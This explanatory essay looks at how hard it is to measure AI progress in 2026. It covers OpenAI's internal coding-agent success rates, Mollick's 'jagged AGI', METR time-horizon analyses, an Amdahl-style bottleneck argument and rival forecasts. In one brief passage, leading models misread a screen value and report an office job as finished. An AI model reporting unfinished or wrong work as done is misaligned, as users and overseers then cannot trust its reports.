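Researchers at OpenAI have had more of that experience than almost anyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks these researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these shares of tasks completed without human help.

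| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A researcher who split the work equally between the two would see an average success rate of 52%, which is 27 percentage points away from the rate for either type.

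In an earlier post with the same main title, OpenAI explained how it judges success. An AI agent read records of researchers' sessions and classified the outcomes of tasks for which it could find out what had happened. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long they would probably have taken a person. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration* quotes that post's sampling rule, a random 2% of conversations from January to July. The November figures use an updated version of the method.

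Leaving out uncertain cases could skew the success rate a lot. If a fifth of the tasks had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. An AI judge may also miss the same kinds of mistakes that agents miss, such as a wrong number in a file that otherwise looks finished.

The improvement since March has at least two possible causes. The agents got better, but researchers may also have learned what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that the figures don't separate the two. If researchers did learn this, it would mean that users can learn where the boundary lies, but forecasters would find it harder to tell how much the agents improved, because part of the rise would reflect human learning.

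Even with that learning, agents failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In the first half of the year, people stepped in at least once during most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Delegating can still make sense, because a 46% chance of saving three hours is a good bet if an attempt costs little and a failure is easy to spot. In Gans's terms, q is high. The researchers act as if the agents are worth using. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the median respondent in an internal survey said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

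When tasks became twice as long, agents' success rate fell from 46% to 35%. It would have fallen to 21% if agents were equally likely to fail at every moment, so task length explains less of the failure rate than one might expect. A likely reason is that agents have uneven abilities and can do some kinds of work at almost any length but other kinds at hardly any.

### A "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He writes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there and calls this state "Jagged AGI". He says the remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

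In one of his examples, Mollick asked Fable to make an engaging version of a university literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. The model researched the course, built a website covering all 35 major works and annotated the poems with comments Auden had made elsewhere. Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was dull, the second was a children's game with bells to ring, and some of the explanations of rhythm and word choice ignored what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

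In another trial, Fable screened 22 business ideas and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if it had come from a team of MBA students. The trial ended before anyone could find out whether Fable could run the business, which is harder than planning it.

These are one expert's impressions of a few projects, and Mollick wonders whether Fable or a vague request caused the dull website. The claim about simple errors also seems a little too strong for AI in general. In December 2026, three other leading models still sometimes misread a value on a screen during office work and reported the job as finished. Such errors have become rare, which makes them easier to overlook.

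If Mollick is right, the boundary will become harder for users to find. Anyone can check a clock reading, but a person without some knowledge of poetry would have accepted Fable's weak explanation of a poem's rhythm.

### Why progress is harder to measure

Forecasters often rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that this progress is also becoming harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked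 models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI capability was already clearly difficult to measure in February. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and METR had to guess how long a person would need for many of the long ones.

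The growth rate of METR's time horizon is much better established than the horizon's length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

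The second reanalysis shows that a tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mainly affects how we interpret past progress, and does less to undermine forecasts that start from horizons of several hours.

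A bigger question for forecasters is how well METR's tasks represent ordinary work. OpenAI's October figures imply that its agents would complete half of tasks lasting roughly two hours, extrapolating from success rates of 46% and 35% on longer tasks. Anthropic's Mythos reached the same 50% success rate on METR tasks lasting about 16 hours, roughly seven times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggest and 41 times as long as Google's suggest.

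Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. The size of the gap between benchmark horizons and those in real use is uncertain, because the figures compare different tasks and Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations. Part of the gap arises because a test has to state its goal fully, whereas a researcher's request to an agent may be only a sentence long. But people's real requests are often short and vague, so a forecast of what AI will do in offices should still start from the shorter horizon.

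### Two readings of the same year

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's abilities.

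Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, drew a different conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

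Mathematics is good evidence that AI can go from producing few results in a field to producing many within about a year. It is weaker evidence about other fields, because software can check a proof, and results elsewhere are often harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on tasks with harder-to-check results may not have sped up in the same way. METR's useless test designs also suggest this.

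Patel's forecast is also demanding because it covers every field, so it fails if even one falls short. If ten fields each had an independent 90% chance of reaching that level by 2030, the chance that all ten would is about 35%. The real chances are not independent, since better general models tend to improve at many things at once, so the forecast is more plausible than this calculation implies. Still, someone could expect astonishing progress in most fields and, without contradiction, bet that at least one will fall short.

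### The bottleneck argument

Whichever fields lag behind could also limit how much the rest of AI's progress achieves. Suppose a job has ten parts that take equally long, and AI makes nine of them instant. The tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole job is at most ten times faster, however good AI is at the other nine. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s:

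speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| What happens to the ten parts | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Five become instant | 50% | 2 times |
| Nine become instant, but checking them takes a tenth of their former time | 19% | 5.3 times |
| Nine become instant | 10% | 10 times |
| Nine become instant and the last is twice as fast | 5% | 20 times |
| Nine become instant and the last is ten times as fast | 1% | 100 times |

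The arithmetic is sound, and OpenAI expects something similar in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and slow progress. Unreliable AI tightens the limit, as the second row shows. OpenAI's October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. A person who did only such tasks with one of these agents would finish at most about 1.9 times as fast. If checking each attempt took a tenth as long as doing the task, the figure would fall to about 1.6.

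The argument assumes, however, that people keep doing the job the same way. When nine of its ten parts take almost no effort, they may do far more of those and less of the tenth. A researcher who is poor at choosing which experiment to run could run them all with enough computing power, but computing power is itself a bottleneck.

Evidence from inside the companies is inconclusive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks had been improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

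Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But a job with ten parts can double in speed when only five of them become instant, long before the last part limits the speedup. People who expect a bottleneck and people who don't would therefore both expect a doubling at this stage.

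### How fast weak spots close

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that the tenth part may not stay slow. As the last rows of the table show, once nine parts are instant, doubling the speed of the tenth doubles the speed of the whole job. So a forecaster who treats today's weak spot as permanent can be wrong by a large factor.

Recent results support this reply. The best clock-reading score rose from about a fifth to two thirds in a year, and the best success rate at simulated housework roughly quadrupled. Cotra, who forecasts AI progress professionally, underestimated it too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. By early March this looked much too low, and Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

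But a computer can check the results in all of these weak spots, which isn't true of most abilities that users and researchers still complain about. METR's staff had to read the AI-designed tests to see that they were useless, and Mollick had to look at the Auden website to see that it was dull. Developers can't generate thousands of automatically graded examples of good taste, as they can for clock reading, so progress on these abilities could be slower, though nobody has tracked them long enough to know.

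In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticized AI agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". The Rundown AI reports that they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.
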